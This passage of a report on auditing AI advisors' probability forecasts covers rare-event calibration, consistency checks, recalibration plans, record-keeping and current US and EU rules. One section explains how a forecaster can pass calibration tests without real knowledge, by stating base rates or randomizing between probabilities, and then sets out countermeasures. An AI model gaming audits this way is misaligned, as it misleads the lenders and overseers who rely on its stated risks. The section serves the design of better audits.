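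The check needs no outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to returns on a single day two, five or ten years away. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, more than three times the next-day figure. Telling the model that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made its probabilities much less consistent. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, so an auditor should ask about them in separate sessions, as different users would. None of the ranges represented a crash. An average error of 0.2 percentage points is harmless when the probability is 40%, but it would be twice the size of a 0.1% risk.

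Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. An advisor can pass a consistency check if it understates every yearly risk tenfold but calculates its ten-year risk correctly from those figures. An advisor that answers 50% to every question also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve. A vendor that trains its advisor to pass these checks may therefore make the checks less useful by weakening the link between consistency and accuracy.

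### Comparison with other forecasters

Banks' VaRs provide good evidence that an independent benchmark can expose a poor forecast. O'Brien and Szerszen built simple alternatives from the banks' own trading results. One type, called GARCH, raises its risk forecast after turbulent days. During the crisis it had fewer breaches than the banks' models, and its breaches didn't cluster. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found that simple models of this type easily outperformed the internal VaRs of seven large international banks. A supervisor who had run such a model alongside a bank's own could have seen the two diverge as markets became turbulent, before there were enough breaches to judge the bank's model.

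Comparing forecasts of events that may never happen can show how much forecasters disagree, but not who is right. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 6%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it at 1%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

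Agreement between advisors can also be misleading, especially if they are language models trained on much of the same text. Option prices give a more independent estimate of the probability of a large fall, but this estimate is usually too high because investors pay extra for protection against crashes.

### Does calibration on frequent events carry over to rare ones?

Each of these substitutes relies to some extent on an advisor's skill carrying over from events the auditor can observe to events the auditor can't. Forecasters disagree about how much of that skill carries over.

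Auditing an advisor on more common events can help because forecasters repeat many of their errors. A forecaster who is overconfident about elections is probably overconfident about market crashes too. In Wessel and colleagues' heat forecasts, the ensembles that were well calibrated for the hottest 10% of temperatures were also well calibrated for record temperatures. The others erred in the same direction on both, but their errors were larger for records. An auditor who had seen only the more common events would have known which ensembles to distrust, but not how large their errors on records would be.

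The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored people's forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of rare political changes over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that people can be skilled at forecasting rare, distant events. But specialists did no better than generalists at predicting changes to national borders.

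The argument against this is that rare events often have causes that play no part in ordinary ones. The banks' VaRs were too cautious in normal years, so an auditor who extrapolated from those years would have expected too few breaches in the crisis. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early results of its tournament. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One surprise proves little about calibration, but the institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of the long-run risks, so nobody could use the accuracy records to tell whether 1% or 6% was the better estimate.

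Results for language models are mixed and don't cover events nearly as rare as real tail risks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated of the five models in Nel's 2025 test, yet it badly understated low probabilities. In Metaculus's summer 2026 results, AI systems nearly matched professional forecasters, but only on an average score, which barely reflects accuracy on small probabilities.

The disagreement is about whether the rare event has the same causes as the frequent ones. A 10% fall in a day probably has much in common with a 5% fall, but the collapse of a currency may not. Miscalibration on frequent events is therefore a good reason to distrust an advisor's crash probabilities, but good calibration on them is only a weak reason for trust.

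An auditor can still give users a range for the risk and let them check whether the uncertainty affects their decision. The near misses in the stock market example implied a yearly risk of between 0.3% and 1.25%. If protection for a year costs 0.1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying anywhere in that range, and if it costs 3%, it isn't worth buying. At 0.8%, the decision depends on how quickly falls become rarer as they get larger, and 40 years of prices may not be enough to show that.

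## Who runs the audit and what follows a failed test

When 16 borrowers default instead of the predicted 10, the vendor will probably blame bad luck, and the lender may want to drop the advisor. The two can avoid this dispute by agreeing on a response to each possible result before any outcomes arrive. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was if monitoring detected an anomaly.

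### A response plan

| Result | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risks too low or too high overall | Shift every log-odds by the same amount | The advisor still ranks cases well |
| Slope clearly different from 1 | Rescale the log-odds | The ranking is still good, but the probabilities are too extreme or too similar |
| Discrimination lost | Withdraw the advisor | Shifting or rescaling can't restore the ranking |
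| Too few events to tell | Limit how people use the advice | The error may exceed the tolerance |
| Error within the tolerance | Continue, and set the date of the next test | The advisor may drift |

To correct a ratio of 1.6, the auditor adds the natural logarithm of 1.6, about 0.47, to the log-odds of every stated probability. A stated 0.1% becomes 0.16%, and a stated 70% becomes 79%. The auditor adjusts the log-odds because multiplying the probabilities by 1.6 would turn 70% into 112%.

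Before withdrawing an advisor, the auditor should check that its discrimination has fallen. With 10 defaults, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.93, so a measured drop may be due to chance. The AUROC can also fall because the borrowers have become more alike, without the advisor getting worse. The plan should name a replacement, such as the lender's previous scoring model, so that nobody keeps a bad advisor for lack of an alternative.

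The most common result for rare events will be "too few events to tell". Suppose the lender accepts a true risk of up to 1.5 times the stated one. The advisor passes if the whole 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio is below 1.5, and fails if the whole interval is above it:

| Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Ratio (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.43) | Pass |
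| 30 | 45 | 1.50 (1.09 to 2.01) | Inconclusive |
| 30 | 60 | 2.00 (1.53 to 2.57) | Fail |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 (0.48 to 1.84) | Inconclusive |

In the last row, the count matches the forecast exactly, but 10 events are too few for a pass.

After an inconclusive result, the lender can act as if the risk were near the top of the interval. It normally buys a $1,000 guarantee against a $100,000 loss when the stated risk is above 1%. If the true risk could be double the stated one, it can start buying at a stated risk of 0.5%. Buying guarantees for the 2,000 cases a year between 0.5% and 1% wastes about $500,000 if the advisor is right and saves about $1 million if the true risk is double. If those are the only two possibilities, the lower threshold saves money on average when the chance of a doubled risk is above one in three.

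Other limits include a maximum loan size and a second opinion from a loan officer. If a bank has to use a model before it has finished validating it, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, similarly suggests telling users about the model's limitations and considering whether to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

### Recalibrating on a few events

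Recalibration replaces the advisor's error with the sampling error of the count, which may be larger. If the true risk is *r* times the stated risk, leaving the advisor alone keeps a squared error of (*r* − 1)² in the ratio. Multiplying the stated risks by the observed-to-expected ratio removes that error on average but adds a variance of *r*/*E*, where *E* is the number of expected events. So recalibration helps on average only if

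*E* > *r* / (*r* − 1)²

| True risk ÷ stated risk | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events needed before recalibration helps | 110 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

A lender that fully recalibrated a perfectly calibrated advisor every year, using about 10 defaults each time, would typically make the advisor's stated risks wrong by about a third.

Recalibrating only after a failed test is worse, because failures occur in years with unusually many defaults. Suppose the true risk is 1.25 times the stated one, and the advisor fails if there are 16 or more defaults when its stated risks imply 10. It then fails in 19% of years, and those years average 17.7 defaults. If the lender responds by multiplying every risk by about 1.77, the advisor's stated risks go from 20% too low to about 42% too high.

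A partial correction is safer. With the strong prior described earlier (*a* = 20), the lender would respond to the same failed tests by multiplying the stated risks by 1.26 on average, which is almost exactly right. But if the true risk were double the stated one, the average correction after a failed test would be only 1.37, and the advisor would still understate the risk considerably. The response plan should specify the prior because it affects which mistake is more likely.

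Rescaling the probabilities, which changes the slope, takes more events than shifting them. With 49 deaths, the surgical audit could only narrow the slope to between 0.59 and 0.95, so with 10 deaths the hospital should not adjust the slope. It should also check whether doctors acted on the advice, since recalibrating on treated patients can hide a real risk. The auditor needs new outcomes to test any correction, because the correction was fitted to the old ones.

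### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A vendor that could lose a customer over a failed test has a reason to aim for a pass instead of good advice. The easiest way to pass is to move every probability toward the base rate. In the earlier example, where salaried borrowers have a 0.04% risk and self-employed borrowers 0.16%, an advisor that can tell them apart could state 0.1% for everybody and pass. Jain and Perchet (2024) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that, in the long run, forecasts that pass can be less informative than the truth but must still be right on average. A vendor that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with less informative forecasts without intending to cheat.

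An advisor that repeats last year's default rate will pass a calibration test only while that rate is stable. But in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass in the long run whatever happens. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) calls such a forecaster a charlatan.

The charlatan's method is to watch its own record and choose at random between two neighboring probabilities. Here is a simplified version, in which the forecaster can state only multiples of 10%. So far, it has said 10% on 100 days, and it rained on 14 of them, 4 too many. It has also said 20% on 100 days, and it rained on 16, 4 too few. Today it tosses a coin to decide between 10% and 20%. The table shows how today changes the total error, which is now 8 days:

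| | Coin picks 10% | Coin picks 20% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.05 |
| No rain | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.05 |

The error grows by only 0.05 a day on average, whether or not it rains, and using steps of 1% cuts that to 0.005. If the two errors are unequal, the forecaster uses a weighted coin. It can always find a suitable pair of probabilities unless one of its probabilities already matches how often it has rained. When it says 0%, rain can only be more frequent than stated, and when it says 100%, rain can only be less frequent, so the forecasts must switch from too low to too high somewhere in between.

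The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The record goes on indefinitely.
- The forecaster learns outcomes as it goes along and can adjust later forecasts. A fixed delay slows the method down but doesn't defeat it.
- Nobody can choose the outcome after seeing the coin toss. An opponent who could would make it rain whenever the forecaster said 10%.
- The auditor checks only calibration, by a rule that the forecaster knows.

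Adding more calibration checks doesn't necessarily help, because later researchers showed that the result also holds for a broader class of similar tests. However, *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) credits the statistician Philip Dawid with showing that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will never fail the test. So a failure over a long enough record is evidence against an advisor, but a pass is only weak evidence that it knows anything.

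In an audit with 10 expected events, a vendor can usually pass by stating the base rate for every case, which is simpler than using Foster and Vohra's method. To guard against both strategies, the auditor should require the advisor to discriminate between cases and to beat the base rate on a proper score. For rare events, the logarithmic score is a better choice than the Brier score. In the example with two kinds of borrower, stating 0.1% for everybody instead of the true risks worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0000004.

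Comparing the advisor with a rival forecaster is a stronger safeguard. The auditor can use the betting test described earlier, with the rival's probabilities in place of the gambler's, so each default multiplies the running product by the rival's stated risk divided by the advisor's. Suppose the advisor states 0.1% for all 10,000 borrowers, and the rival correctly states 0.04% for half of them and 0.16% for the rest. In a typical year, 2 salaried and 8 self-employed borrowers default. The repaid loans almost cancel out, which leaves

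0.4² × 1.6⁸ ≈ 6.9

so the evidence favors the rival by about 7 to 1. After two such years, it is 47 to 1. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* describes a proof by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, a test of this kind either identifies that forecaster or the other one's forecasts were close to the truth. In the second case, users of the weaker advisor lose little.

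Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test instead groups cases by the pair of probabilities the two advisors assigned, and checks each advisor within each group. In two of these groups, the advisor's probability is 0.1%, which implies 5 defaults in each. There are 8 defaults in the group where the rival's probability is 0.16%, and 2 in the group where it is 0.04%. Neither difference from 5 is statistically significant on its own, so this test would need more years of data than the direct comparison.

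Both methods need a rival with some predictive skill. For a lender, a simple regression fitted to its own past loans may be enough, and it can run in the background on every application. If an expensive advisor can't outperform the regression, the lender has a good reason to stop paying for it, even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated.

### Who should hold the records

Somebody has to keep the log and run these tests. Suppose 50 lenders use the same advisor, and each makes 2,000 loans a year at a stated risk of 0.1%:

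| Who runs the audit | Access | Independence | Expected defaults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows every model version, but learns outcomes only if lenders report them | Poor, because it sells the advisor | 100 if every lender reports |
| One lender | Has the borrowers' files, decisions and outcomes, but often not the model | Mixed | 2 |
| Regulator | Can demand records from the lenders it supervises | Good, if it has the expertise | 40 if it supervises 20 of them |
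| Shared body | Has whatever its members agree to send | Good, if vendors don't control it | Up to 100 |

A lender is only partly independent because it loses money on bad forecasts but may also benefit from low ones. For example, if it uses the forecasts to set its capital, a lower stated risk lets it hold less capital. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends review by people with enough expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get the model changed. A lender's audit team may lack the expertise that a vendor's staff usually have.

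Dividing the work makes sense. The lender can record each piece of advice and its outcome, since nobody else sees both. It can send a copy or a hash of each record to a shared body, which runs the test under the agreed plan. The vendor should supply the version history and see the results, but shouldn't be able to remove cases. A regulator can set the format of the records and inspect a sample.

Weather services already cooperate in this way. Members of the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, exchange core weather observations freely, so each can check its forecasts far beyond its own borders. Forecasting centers also calculate scores by a common procedure and send them to lead centers, including one at ECMWF, which publish comparisons. The common procedure matters as much as the data, because disagreement over what counts as a default can spoil a pooled audit, just as different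 definitions of sepsis do.

Lenders and hospitals can't copy this completely, because a person's debts and illnesses are confidential, unlike rainfall. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that can't legally be shared without consent. A vendor's privacy commitments to its business customers may also stop it from sharing information. Without individual records, a shared body can't check whether a lender classified a default correctly, notice that two lenders counted the same borrower, or rerun old cases on a new model.

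Like hospitals, lenders can instead pool counts of expected and observed events, broken down by risk group and model version. When events are rare, even a count can identify someone, such as the only borrower to default at a small rural lender. Differential privacy, a standard protection, adds random noise to a count so that it is hard to tell whether any one person is in it. At a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by about 1.4. If five lenders with 2 expected defaults each add their own noise, the total typically changes by about 3.2, which is as much as a total of 10 expected defaults varies by chance. If they send exact counts to a body they trust, that body can add noise once, which typically changes the total by only about 1.4.

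### What the rules ask for now

The table covers rules and guidance for AI advice in general. Capital rules for banks' own default models are stricter, as the ECB's yearly tests show.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Requires a calibration test? | Says what to do with too few events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No | No | Only in general terms |
| OCC examiner framework (US banks) | No | No | No, though it mentions rare harmful events |
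| NIST AI 800-4 (US) | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| US medical-device rules | Yes | Not in general | No |

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the guidance SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation, as the guidance describes it, includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the errors are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The bank chooses its own tests and thresholds. The guidance allows the timing and type of validation to depend on the available data, but sets no minimum number of events. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

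SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. If a regression and a language model both estimate a borrower's risk of default at 0.6%, the guidance covers only the regression. The bank is supposed to decide for itself which controls suit the language model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The agencies don't appear to have published it by early December.

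The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the US government's new name for AI, announced a framework for bank examiners on November 4. The framework is intended mainly for generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. It rates risk by what could go wrong and how much the system can do without human approval, so a simple program that can move money may be rated riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". This comes closest to addressing the problem of rare outcomes, but the framework sets no enforceable standards.

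NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, lists problems with monitoring but gives no instructions for doing it. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to measure. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. This is a particular problem for audits with few events.

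The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness and those used in many medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

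The EU AI Act requires vendors to state how accurate a high-risk system is but doesn't prescribe calibration as the measure, so a vendor might report only an AUROC. Vendors and users must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An auditor of three-year loans needs the logs for more than three years, so a lender should require that longer period in its contract with the vendor.

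In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. Like other incident reports, these reports can't establish calibration. The FDA can order a manufacturer to run a surveillance study of certain higher-risk devices, but it doesn't do so routinely. The monitoring plan in its 2025 draft guidance is only a recommendation. Some software that advises doctors doesn't legally count as a device.

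One part of the FDA's rules resembles a response plan. A manufacturer can ask the agency to approve changes to an AI device in advance, along with the method for making and testing them. It could use this to specify how many events it will wait for before recalibrating, how much it will adjust the stated risks, and which new patients it will test the adjusted risks on. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.
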